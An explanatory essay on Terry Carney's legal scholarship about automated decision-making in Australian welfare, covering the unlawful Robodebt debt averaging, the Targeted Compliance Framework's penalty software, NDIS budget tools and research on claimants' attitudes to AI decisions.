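# Terry Carney on artificial intelligence in welfare and the protection of vulnerable claimants

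## Who is Terry Carney, and what does his 2020 article argue?

Terry Carney is an Australian scholar of social security law and a long-standing critic of how his country has automated its welfare system. In *Artificial Intelligence in Welfare* (2020), an article for the Monash University Law Review, he considers whether governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) to run benefits without harming the people who live on them. He answers, roughly, that they can, but calls Australia's record up to then "very mixed".

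Welfare attracts automation because it is expensive and repetitive. Carney (2026) notes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that human services take about a third of Australian government spending, and many countries chose social security as an early target for digital projects. Centrelink, the service that pays Australia's social security benefits, has used computers for decades, but they now do more of the decision-making. Carney now uses the term automated decision-making (ADM) to mean computation that effectively replaces an official's decision rather than merely helping with it.

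### A scholar who sat on the tribunal

Carney is an emeritus professor at the University of Sydney Law School. For nearly forty years he also sat part-time on the federal tribunals that reviewed social security decisions, first the Social Security Appeals Tribunal and then the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which absorbed it. According to the biographical note in *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026), the text of a public lecture he gave in December 2025 in a series named after him, he has also been president of the International Academy of Law and Mental Health, chaired the National Advisory Council on Social Welfare, and served on several state inquiries into child welfare, guardianship and health law. In *Automation in Social Security* (2020), a companion paper to the Monash article, he writes that "we" redrafted the Social Security Act in 1991 so that "very patient citizens"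 could work out their own rate of payment.

The note to the lecture also calls him "instrumental in ruling 'robodebt' to be unlawful". From 2016, the robodebt scheme automatically raised welfare debts from averaged tax data. The tribunal's first level heard such cases in private and did not publish its reasons, so a ruling there helped only the person who brought the case. Carney then made the argument publicly in *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), a post for a public law blog, where he complained that Australia's justice machinery had "failed to expose the emperor's lack of (legal) clothes". He had already ruled against the scheme, so he is not a detached observer of it, but the Federal Court reached the same conclusion on its legality in November 2019.

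### From a Centrelink decision to a tribunal and a court

Centrelink recalculates payments for people of working age each fortnight. It takes the person's pre-tax income for that fortnight, ignores anything below a threshold, and cuts the payment by a set amount for each dollar above it. Working credits soften the effect for people whose work comes and goes. Pensions and family payments depend on annual income instead. Carney (2018) explains in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* that the Act gives Centrelink no power to use a fortnightly average in place of the person's actual income for the fortnight. Nobody in this process carries a formal burden of proof of the kind a court would impose. The official has to be satisfied of the relevant facts; otherwise, the existing position generally stands.

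A claimant who thinks the decision is wrong must first ask Centrelink to have an authorised review officer reconsider it. No outside body will look at the case until that has happened. During the Robodebt years, the department added an earlier step that no statute required, a reconsideration by the original decision-maker. Carney reports that an "explanation" from a subject-matter expert quietly replaced this step some time in 2022. He suspects that claimants still mistake the explanation for another compulsory step.

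The next stage is the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), which replaced the AAT in 2024 and charges no fee in social security cases. It conducts merits review, in which a tribunal member reconsiders the facts and the law in place of the original official and makes the "correct or preferable" decision. The member normally follows government policy unless the individual case gives strong reasons not to. A claimant who loses is entitled to a second hearing in the tribunal, which is unusual in Australian administrative law. The tribunal's president can also refer a case of wider significance to a Guidance and Appeals Panel, whose decisions other members, except judges, must take into account.

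A court's role is narrower. In judicial review, the judge decides whether the decision was lawful and the process fair, but not whether a different lawful decision would have been better. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, calls this remedy very powerful where it applies, but costly to bring and confined to clear illegality. Most people never reach a tribunal or a court. Carney calculates that about one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

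All of these avenues require a "decision", which the High Court held in 1990 generally means a final and operative outcome. When a program stops someone's payment overnight, it isn't obvious that anybody has made one. Parliament dealt with this problem in stages, which Carney sets out in the companion paper. Officials could record decisions by computer from 1989, and in 1999 they gained a general authority to make them by computer. Since 2001 the law has deemed the computer's output to be a reviewable decision, as if a human had taken part. Some payments had such a rule earlier. If an approved program automatically cut or cancelled an age pension, the 1991 Act treated this as a decision by the Secretary, the head of the department.

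So a claimant can challenge a program's decision, but not solely because a program made it. Robodebt's legal fault was the averaging and the lack of proof of any debt. The same permission does not extend everywhere, and Carney thinks automated "casework" decisions would be much more problematic in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which gives disabled people individual budgets for support. Claimants also can't challenge the steps leading to a decision. For example, a job seeker can ask the tribunal to review the penalty that demerit points eventually bring, but not to remove a point.

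### Inevitable, and possibly good

The Monash article starts from the claim that AI in public administration is "both inevitable and potentially quite beneficial". The companion paper explains most clearly why Carney thinks it is inevitable. Governments want the savings, and he expects machine learning (programs that find their own patterns in data and adjust to them) to beat human systems on cost, reliability and even quality. He then turns to the practical task of designing the systems well and keeping their decisions lawful, transparent and open to review.

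This forecast has held up. By 2026, Carney described all levels of Australian government as deploying automation and AI, including chatbots. It is weaker as an argument, because knowing that governments will automate something does not settle whether they should automate a particular program. Carney seems to have thought so too, since three years after the article, in *The Automated Welfare State*, he recommended a more critical attitude to "the push for automated administration in the first place".

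The benefits come from two kinds of AI. Assistive AI offers access, efficiency and convenience. For example, Centrelink's smartphone apps, which are discussed in the companion paper, let recipients check a payment, download a letter, see their next appointment and upload a document without visiting an office. What Carney calls augmentive AI uses machine learning and can take over judgment, and he thinks its potential gains are even larger.

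Robodebt does not fit this scheme well. It went beyond convenience by taking decisions away from people, yet it learned nothing and applied the same crude calculation to everyone. Carney has also changed how he describes it. In *The New Digital Future for Welfare* he called it a "machine-learning method". By the time of the companion paper he was calling it "only a simple automation system" and describing machine learning proper as still largely at the design or pilot stage in Australian social security. In 2026 he thought it a stretch to call Robodebt any form of ADM. The label matters because, if the worst harm came from the simplest technology, a system's sophistication is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and the assistive and augmentive categories are more useful for understanding what AI might offer than for predicting where it will cause harm.

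### The risks, and why the record was "very mixed"

Carney weighs these benefits against several risks. AI can disadvantage "technology poor" clients, meaning people without the devices, connection or skills that online administration requires. A badly designed system can fail to reflect the principles of social welfare, and can also leave people without proper accountability or redress when it makes mistakes. He thinks machine learning increases the danger of bad design.

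In the companion paper, Carney describes technology-poor clients who can't find or upload the documents Centrelink wants, or who lose the connection halfway. Others get so caught up in the online process that they never learn an independent tribunal exists, or are too worn out to use it. He calls this "lock-in deflection". It is hard to measure because the people it affects don't appeal.

His worry about redress owes a lot to years of reading Centrelink files. Someone whose payment was mistakenly cut years ago can claim full arrears if Centrelink never gave them adequate notice of the cut. If it did, they had thirteen weeks to object, and after that they recover money only from the date of the correction. The amount they recover therefore depends on the exact wording of an old letter. But the file Centrelink sends contains only the raw data that generated the letter, buried among codes, even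 though staff could easily run the data again and print a copy. Members of the older appeals tribunal could partly overcome such problems because they received the whole file and could search Centrelink's mainframe. They sometimes found, for instance, that staff had recorded a client's income under the wrong payment. They lost that access when the tribunal came into line with the AAT's other work.

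With machine learning, even a complete file might not explain the result, but Carney does not treat this problem as wholly new. He follows the legal scholar Henrik Palmer Olsen and colleagues, who hold that how people use an algorithm's output needs explaining more than its inner workings do. For an Australian tribunal, he says, the question is whether the person understands the basis of the decision and the information that went into it. That standard is sensible for one claimant at a hearing, but it would do less to reveal a bias that shows up only across thousands of cases.

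In the article, Carney attributes Australia's uneven record to poor or rushed design, poor understanding of who the clients are, and inadequate understanding of how contracted-out services behave. He had been blunter about poor design in 2019, when he presented an earlier paper on the same theme at a conference in Canberra. *Robo-debt offers lessons for closing AI gaps in public administration*, a preview of that event, reports that he described Robodebt as a "trinity of failings" in mathematics, law and AI design, and the social security experience as "nearly all 'blunder'".

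Carney criticises officials for designing systems around clients who can cope. Social security recipients are disproportionately vulnerable because of age, location, mental illness or a lack of education, and he argues that this calls for particular care to avoid discrimination. ParentsNext, a program for sole parents of young children, did not take this care. Under its rules, parents reported by smartphone by default, with no adequate check that they could manage it, and were expected to report on the day of each activity. A parent who failed to report could lose income, and Carney says the state had generated the "liability to fail".

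The point about contractors is the least obvious of the three and perhaps the most distinctive. Australia pays private agencies to find work for the unemployed, and those agencies also record whether a client had an acceptable reason for missing an obligation. By law, a Centrelink official should make that judgment. According to Carney, the contracts had in practice handed the coding to the agencies, and he says the agencies gave it to front-desk clerical staff with a checklist of standard excuses, where a skilled caseworker might have asked a question or two. The software and the contracts both contributed to the problem, so examining only the software would have missed much of it. Carney returned to this idea in 2026, when he cited the relevant pages of the Monash article for the claim that contracting out makes welfare more burdensome to deal with.

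### The balance in the title

The article's subtitle is "Striking the Vulnerability Balance?", and its abstract weighs the access, efficiency and convenience that AI offers against the risks to technology-poor clients and the errors of badly designed systems. The companion paper similarly describes Centrelink's apps as convenient for many people, but lists as drawbacks that they blur how decisions get made, move dealings with claimants out of the office and into a "virtual" space, and challenge traditional protections of citizens' rights. Carney also wants people to compare AI with the human system it would replace, rather than with an ideal one. The abstract of *Automation in Social Security* describes technological change as neither wholly good nor wholly bad, and calls for a comparative assessment of its benefits and harms. Carney criticises human decision-making too, writing that tribunal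 members tend to overrate the quality of the decisions they deliver orally on the spot, and may choose that route because it is less work.

Carney favours a benchmark adapted from Alan Turing's test, in which a jury judges the quality and acceptability of human and AI decisions without knowing which is which. This would be a useful check, but the jury would see only cases that ended in a decision, and much of Carney's concern is for people who give up before then.

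Going by the abstract, the question mark in the title means that a balance is possible but Australia had not reliably struck it. I would not read more into it than that, since Carney ends a great many of his titles this way.

The article comes midway through a longer shift in Carney's work. His 2018 papers criticised Robodebt on legal grounds and urged the government to fix it before it damaged public confidence in what machine learning could do for administration. In *Vulnerability*, from the same year, he judged the concept of vulnerability a productive lens but too ill-defined to offer more than "false hope" for reforming social security law. In the 2020 article he moves from Robodebt to the design of AI across welfare. By 2023 he was calling for new kinds of remedy. In his lecture and articles of 2025 and 2026, he argues that reform has largely restored protection for individuals but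 done too little about errors that affect everyone in a program at once.

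## What went wrong when Australia automated welfare debts and penalties?

Carney's criticism of automated welfare in Australia focuses mainly on two programs. Under Robodebt, the government demanded money back from people who had received benefits. The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) suspends, cuts or cancels the payments of job seekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Robodebt calculated debts unlawfully from the start. The TCF's design was more defensible, but its software and contractors often applied the rules badly.

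### How Robodebt produced a debt

Employers tell the tax office how much they paid someone over a period, which may be a whole year, but Centrelink needs to know what the person earned each fortnight. Comparing the two sets of records turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. According to Carney's 2018 article on digital welfare, staff investigated about 7 per cent of them before Robodebt. They asked the person for payslips, or used legal powers to get records from employers and banks. Pursuing most of the rest would have cost more than it brought in.

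From July 2016, an online system pursued them automatically. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving the latest compensation, Justice Beach (2026) dates the scheme as a whole from about July 2015 and describes how it worked. The system spread the tax office's income figure evenly over the period and compared the fortnightly average with the income the person had reported. Centrelink then asked the person to explain any difference. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, the scheme steered people to a website, and the letters at first left out the helpline number. If a person could not supply enough information, Centrelink calculated a debt from the average and collected it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

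A simplified, made-up example shows the error. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200. The person claims it only while out of work and reports everything correctly.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
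| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Correct benefit | $0 | $600 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit after averaging | $200 | $200 |

Centrelink correctly paid $600 in each fortnight without work. Averaging assigns the person an income of $1,000 in those fortnights, which would entitle them to only $200. The alleged overpayment is therefore $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total, although the person owes nothing. Averaging also implies that they were entitled to $200 a fortnight while working, but they made no claim then, so this does not reduce the alleged debt.

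Averaging is reliable only for people whose income stays the same. In his 2025 lecture, Carney cites departmental data showing that fewer than one client in ten had a stable fortnightly income. Real debts shrank much as the invented one does. Carney reproduces examples that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, gave in 2017. One debt fell from $5,874.53 to zero and another from $2,203.24 to $332.21. Because these cases were selected, they show how large the errors could be but not how common they were.

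### Why the debts were unlawful

Carney makes the legal argument most briefly in a 2018 blog post. A social security debt exists only if a provision of the Act creates one, and no provision creates a debt because two databases disagree. Centrelink therefore had to show that it had paid someone more than they were entitled to in particular fortnights. Dividing a person's annual income by 26 could not show that, because the average doesn't reveal what they earned in any given fortnight.

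Robodebt also reversed the onus of proof. Legally, there was no debt unless Centrelink could establish one, even if a payslip was missing. The data-matching law let Centrelink act on a discrepancy after giving 28 days' notice, but Carney reads it as leaving the ordinary rules on debts in place, apart from a narrow exception for overpayments during the notice period.

Carney also thought it "inconceivable" that averaging could meet the required standard of proof. Under the High Court's 1938 decision in *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a more serious allegation calls for stronger evidence. An alleged debt is serious because it can damage someone's credit standing, and they may have to disclose it when applying to enter a profession.

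Carney argued that Centrelink had to find the missing records when the person couldn't easily provide them. Some debts went back seven years, yet until late 2016 Centrelink's website advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Many former employers had closed. But Centrelink could compel surviving employers and banks to hand over records, and had routinely done so before.

Carney did not claim that everyone who received a notice had been paid correctly. He thought it sensible to ask the person for records first, because that was quicker and cheaper. He wanted the tribunal to set aside an averaged debt and order Centrelink to recalculate it from actual fortnightly earnings. He thought simply declaring that no debt existed was less satisfactory, because Centrelink could later raise a properly calculated one and people would find that odd.

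The government never gave a proper legal answer to this argument. Carney complained that Centrelink asserted a legal basis without explaining it, either publicly or before the tribunal. Ministers and agencies instead defended the scheme publicly as a way to recover taxpayers' money, and Centrelink maintained that people who disputed a debt were responsible for finding the evidence.

The government also claimed, in a proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015, that the new approach would not change how Centrelink assessed income. This was partly true, because Centrelink's older guidelines allowed averaging as a last resort, but they also required evidence that a debt existed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) draws a similar distinction between the calculation, which had stayed the same, and the information used in it, which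 had changed.

The defence failed in the case of Deanna Amato, a local government employee. She learned of her debt in January 2019, when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. Centrelink said she owed $2,754 for study payments in 2012. It had sent its letters to an old address. Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019) announced the result of her test case on 27 November 2019, when the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Justice Davies found "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the government also conceded that adding a 10 per cent penalty and taking the refund were unlawful.

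The orders vindicated Carney on both the averaging and the onus of proof, as he pointed out within days in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?* (Carney, 2019). Because the government conceded just before trial, the court never had to rule on a contested defence. It is hard to see what that defence would have been, though, and Beach writes that the Commonwealth had no proper legal basis "by its own confession". The minister at the time, Stuart Robert, called the change a "refinement" that affected a "small cohort".

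### The scale and the settlements

In his lecture, Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Beach counts about 433,000 people and at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts, of which the government recovered about $751 million. The two counts may cover different groups. In the class action, for instance, debts based on averaging are separate from those that Centrelink calculated using income details people sent in after a Robodebt letter.

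Carney compares 20,000 debts a year under the manual process with 20,000 a week at Robodebt's peak. If anything, this understates the change, because the Ombudsman's figure for the earlier period, which Carney quoted in 2018, was about 20,000 compliance interventions a year, and some of those presumably ended without a debt.

The first class action settlement, in 2021, paid about $112 million. The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, then disclosed thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action tried to reopen the settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled this claim too, so no court has ruled on it.

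Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million in compensation and up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Carney puts the total cost of Robodebt at $2.4 billion. Most people who repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who repaid nothing can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Larger individual claims can include up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

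Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered. That is fewer than a third of Beach's 433,000, although not all of those people necessarily qualified. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that payments on individually assessed claims should start in mid-2028.

### Demerit points and payment suspensions

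The TCF replaced an older penalty system that Carney calls notoriously harsh. The 2020 companion paper to his lecture dates the TCF's nationwide start to July 2018, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) also gives 2018. The mid-2019 date in the lecture appears to be a slip.

Job seekers use a phone app to report what they have done, and a green, orange and red display shows how close they are to a penalty. When someone misses a requirement, their payment is first suspended, then resumes with back pay once they comply. If they had no valid reason, they also receive a demerit point. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether they are capable of meeting their obligations. Those it finds capable enter the Penalty Zone, where a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third,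 the payment is cancelled, and the person faces a four-week wait and has to reapply.

About 70 per cent of job seekers deal with private employment providers. Carney objected in 2020 that these providers left front-desk clerks to code people's excuses from a checklist. ParentsNext, which used the same kind of phone reporting, went nationwide in the same month as the TCF. It took in parents who had a child under six and had received Parenting Payment for more than six months without earnings.

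The best test of his objection came five years later, in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Between July and September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers who were with providers and found that 51 per cent were not capable of meeting the requirements in their plans, most often because of newly disclosed information. We would expect this if nobody had asked the right questions earlier. But some people may have preferred not to tell a provider about their illness or family, and some providers may not have written down what they heard.

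Services Australia also overturned 27 per cent of the 18,170 "persistent" failures it investigated between April 2022 and July 2024. The most common reasons were illness and confusion, such as complying on the wrong day. These figures show that a conversation with an official often changed the result, but they don't isolate the effect of the checklist, and they mostly concern people who already had several demerits.

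Carney did not foresee the most clear-cut illegality, which arose from a change in the law two years after his article. Until April 2022, the Act said that an official "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that the official would also consider whether the penalty was appropriate. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment at once when an official recorded that a person in the Penalty Zone had no reasonable excuse for a third failure.

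This affected 964 people before the head of the employment department paused such cancellations in July 2024. The department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers knew how the system worked, while the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. The same Act required the department to adopt a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice and accessibility, but more than three years later it had not done so.

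First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the service. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80. The Commonwealth Ombudsman nevertheless judged the process unfair because people who disputed the outcome had to find evidence about events up to three years old, a requirement similar to one under Robodebt.

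The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the whole Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), evaluating its software, interviewing staff and examining the law, according to *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, a statement issued through the employment department (DEWR). Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. It also compared the TCF with programs in New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. None relied on high automation, and any automation they used was mostly for analysis rather than enforcement, according to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*.

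Deloitte's figures also suggest that Carney was too generous in 2020 when he commended the TCF for relying mainly on suspension and back pay. In a single quarter, 194,670 of the 641,135 people with obligations (30.4 per cent) had a payment suspended, while only about 50 decisions a quarter led to a permanent loss of income. The small number of permanent penalties understates the harm, because even a short gap in payments could leave someone unable to pay the rent. A single adult needed about $978 a fortnight to reach the poverty line in 2025, and the usual unemployment payment was well below that.

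Carney now makes this point himself, and credits the Ombudsman with saying that even a short suspension can be "catastrophic". In the passage he cites, however, the Ombudsman says this about cancellation. In his lecture, Carney also reports an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy body, that about 310,000 people were at risk of cancellation because the system started a 28-day deadline too early. The Ombudsman noted concerns about those cancellations but did not investigate them.

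### Was technology to blame?

Carney cites a 2025 article by Paul Henman, a social policy scholar who has worked with him on automated decisions, for the view that the fault in Robodebt lay in an "overly responsive" public service culture, in which officials were too ready to give ministers what they wanted. Henman argues that the technology was not to blame, and subtitled the article "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure".

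The Royal Commission's findings, which Beach quotes at length, strongly support this view. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the Cabinet proposal said it would not, and did not mention averaging. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. These were human decisions, made by officials before the scheme began. The government later kept the scheme going despite legal advice and repeated tribunal rulings against averaging.

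Automation still greatly increased the harm. Staff had been able to check only about 7 per cent of discrepancies, which limited the damage a bad rule could do. Software removed both that limit and the official who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor" in the harm.

In his 2026 article, Carney calls Robodebt a failure of public administration and an abuse of political leadership, but also a form of automated decision-making, because notices were automatic and there were no human decision-makers. That description is useful because it focuses on what the system did to people rather than how sophisticated the software was.

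Henman's explanation fits the TCF less well. Nothing in the Ombudsman's account suggests that anyone set out to cancel those 964 payments unlawfully or hid legal advice about them. Staff misunderstood one another, and the software kept applying a rule that Parliament had changed. A different public service culture might have caught the mistake sooner, but a routine check of the program against the new Act would have done so too.

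## How does Carney weigh efficiency against justice for vulnerable claimants?

Carney usually approaches this question through the idea of vulnerability, although he has never entirely trusted it. In his 2018 paper, he liked that it draws attention to people's dependence on one another, whereas older liberal thinking expects everyone to manage alone. But he thought it too vague for a statute, because calling someone vulnerable doesn't settle whether the cause lies in the person or their circumstances, whether a gambling habit counts, or whether the law should respond.

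He also distrusted how governments use the label "vulnerable". Australian child welfare law once let the state intervene when it thought a child faced "exposure to moral danger", but parliaments repealed most such provisions because they were vague and easy to abuse. In 2018, social security law still used the word "vulnerable" to restrict how some young people could spend their benefits. Bielefeld argues in *Cashless Welfare Transfers for 'Vulnerable' Welfare Recipients* that governments use the term to stigmatise recipients and that it lends itself to coercive surveillance.

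The American legal theorist Martha Fineman argues that everyone is vulnerable, to a degree that varies over a lifetime, and that we should ask how well institutions reduce this vulnerability or compensate for it. An obvious objection is that we can't use the word to identify who needs help most if it applies to everyone. Carney cites the legal scholar Jonathan Herring, who thinks the theory's benefit outweighs this drawback because it breaks the habit of treating people as self-sufficient.

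In his 2025 lecture, Carney adopts a classification from the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, because anyone can fall ill or grow old. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, such as losing a job. Pathogenic vulnerability is the kind that society or government creates. Carney classes Robodebt as mainly pathogenic and calls the TCF a classic situational case, because it worsened the risks for people already living on very little. But the TCF could equally count as pathogenic, because his point about a state-generated "liability to fail" under ParentsNext also applies to the TCF's phone reporting.

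Carney's view has developed without reversing. He discussed Fineman in 2018, and in 2025 he still called vulnerability a contested concept and did not propose it as a legal test. But he now uses the concept to trace harm to its source, and to argue that law should change the institutions responsible as well as help individuals. A government that knows the source of a harm must still decide how much speed or money to give up to prevent it.

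### How automation makes claiming harder

In his 2026 article, Carney describes the effort of dealing with a welfare program as an "administrative burden". Researchers first used the term for the work of finding out about a program and complying with its rules, and for the psychological strain involved. They have since added the work of getting mistakes corrected. These burdens fall hardest on people with little money, education or confidence in dealing with officials. Governments sometimes create them by accident and sometimes on purpose, for example by requiring an internal review before anyone can go to a tribunal.

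Carney accepts that the "digital divide", the gap between people who can use online services and people who can't, exists whether or not a computer makes the decisions. He thinks automation makes it worse by removing the person who might have helped. Some job seekers in Australia handle everything online and have no case manager. Those who get a case manager because they need more help finding work must still report through an app.

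After a failed upload, the burdens add up, because the claimant has to notice that the document never arrived, work out whom to tell and then prove what happened. Carney notes that even a tribunal member may struggle to tell a dropped connection from a report the person never started. By then, some people are too worn out to appeal, which he called "lock-in deflection" in 2020. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that researchers have not yet shown that administrative burden affects access to review, as opposed to access to benefits. The tiny share of Robodebt cases that reached the tribunal fits his explanation, but people may also have given up because of the compulsory internal review or because they believed the debt was real.

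He had a similar concern about replacing human contact with chatbots. The agency that runs the NDIS piloted one called Nadia, which would read people's emotions and lighten the mood by mentioning their favourite sports team. Nadia needed to learn from many real clients, and the agency dropped it because one wrong decision could disrupt a disabled person's life. In *The Automated Welfare State*, Carney agreed, and doubted that any chatbot could yet meet the standard such clients need. That doubt is now dated, because chatbots have improved enormously since 2023. His worry about wrong decisions has held up better, because a system that learns from real clients also makes its early mistakes on them.

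### Comparing computers with officials

In 2020 Carney called economic efficiency the "principal driver" of AI adoption and complained that everything else at stake lacked rigorous, independent accounting. Services Australia used similar reasoning for a machine-learning pilot that ranks possible debts. It told Information Age that the pilot made "workload prioritisation more efficient" and that customers did not interact with it. The pilot may still affect them, because the ranking influences whose debt staff look at first.

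Efficiency can also help claimants. Carney credits early computerisation at Centrelink with preventing worse errors as the agency lost staff and expertise. He also suggests automation might reduce "noise", the chance variation that can lead two officials to decide the same case differently.

In comparing statistical tools with caseworkers in employment services, Carney considers the consequences of a decision as well as its accuracy. Australia has long used a statistical tool to predict who will stay unemployed longest. Such tools do much better than random allocation but still misplace people. In Flanders, a machine-learning version was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly class job seekers as high-risk if they were born abroad. Caseworkers misjudge people too, and Carney says their claim to understand the causes better "may or may not be borne out in practice". For him, a lot depends on what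 follows a high-risk label, which helps someone if it leads to voluntary training and hurts them if it leads to compulsory work in return for benefits. He sees less danger where a caseworker has the final say, as in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia.

This is why he wants the blind jury comparison he adapts from Turing. He suggests using it as "one key benchmark", not necessarily as a formal test. It would discourage people from excusing faults in an official that they would condemn in a program. But it would miss a bias like the Flemish one unless the jurors saw many cases together.

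By 2023 Carney had added that governments should, at a minimum, reject automation that removes or restricts personal tailoring, human judgement or discretion where these serve a program's agreed goals. He makes no exception for large savings, so this condition works more like a limit than a factor to weigh against efficiency. People could still disagree about which kinds of discretion a program needs.

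### Who should judge the trade-off?

Judgments about Carney's trade-off between efficiency and justice might depend on who makes them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many extra wrongful rejections of eligible claimants they would accept in return for a faster decision. The researchers randomly assigned people either to answer for themselves or to guess how the other group, claimants or non-claimants, would answer.

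| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 (20% claimants) | 1,462 (48% claimants) | 800 (50% claimants) |
| Choice | AI or a public servant | AI or a public servant | One of two AI programs |
| Time saved by AI | 1–6 weeks of an 8-week wait | 0–3 weeks of a 4-week wait | 0–50% of 40 working days |
| Extra wrongful rejections | 5–30% | 0–20% | 0–50% |
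| Average trade accepted | 2.4 percentage points for one week | 5 percentage points for one week | 0.2 percentage points for each 1% of time saved |

In the first two experiments, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants' ratings averaged about six points lower than non-claimants' and were lower in every combination of speed and error. British participants slightly preferred a human even when the AI was equally fast and accurate.

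Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the first experiment and 4.2 in the second, even though the researchers paid the British participants for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants showed no significant error. The researchers found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, made non-claimants better at guessing.

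In the third experiment, claimants gave speed only about half the weight that non-claimants did but, surprisingly, also gave slightly less weight to accuracy. So claimants' reluctance in the earlier experiments may not come from caring more about errors. Dong and colleagues suggest that other things matter to claimants which non-claimants fail to recognise. Carney's work suggests these might include contact with a person, but the experiments did not test this. Telling British participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to a human made no significant difference to their preferences.

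These results support Carney's demand that governments design automated systems with the people who will use them, which he calls a "non-negotiable first step". They also suggest that a jury drawn from the general public would favour AI more than claimants do. But the gaps are modest, and the researchers recruited everyone through an online survey platform, which probably left out many of the technology-poor people Carney worries about most. Wrongly rejecting a claim is also a different kind of mistake from demanding money that someone doesn't owe.

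### Tailoring and consistency in disability budgets

Disability support is harder to judge because no single budget is correct. The NDIS initially promised to fit support to each person and let them control the spending. People had to assemble medical evidence of their needs, which favoured those who could afford specialists or knew how the system worked. Treating like cases alike is therefore a matter of justice as well as a way to cut costs. As the scheme grew and qualified planners ran short, administrators turned towards standard methods. In a 2019 paper, Carney and four co-authors described this as tailor-made planning meeting "Taylorism and the algorithms". Taylorism is named after the engineer who standardised factory work.

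In 2021 the agency proposed to score people with functional tests. The scores would help decide who could join the scheme and then assign each person one of 400 template budgets. *The Automated Welfare State* records that one aim was fairness between people with and without a good file of medical reports. Critics called the proposal "robo-planning" and expected smaller, less suitable packages. The government shelved it that July. Carney saw a precedent in the disability pension. Applicants once had to show that they were 85 per cent incapable of work in their own circumstances. In the 1990s a points score from impairment tables replaced much of that inquiry and, together with related changes, significantly reduced the number who qualified.

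The agency's new tool is the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). An accredited assessor uses it in an interview with the participant, and the results help determine the budget. Specialist reports will no longer have the same role. This removes an advantage for people who can pay for reports, but it may also leave out information that doesn't come up in the interview.

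Carney expects that a tribunal will be able to do little more than run the scoring again, but he still thinks such "low-wattage" review can contribute significantly to justice. Van Toorn (2025), who has written with Carney about NDIS algorithms, is harsher. In *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*, she predicts that the means of redress will be "vanishingly thin". Her view seems more accurate, because rescoring could correct an answer that the assessor recorded wrongly but could not account for a need that the tool doesn't cover.

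On 14 May 2026, the government introduced a Bill to change the NDIS. It argued in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) that the scheme's costs were growing far faster than those of any comparable program. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected that the Bill would let computers decide people's support needs and access to funding, while leaving the content of the safeguards to later guidance. By late August, the NDIS (2026) had announced that Parliament had passed new laws. Separately, some participants' budgets are shrinking over the 12 months from 1 October, according to the NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026).

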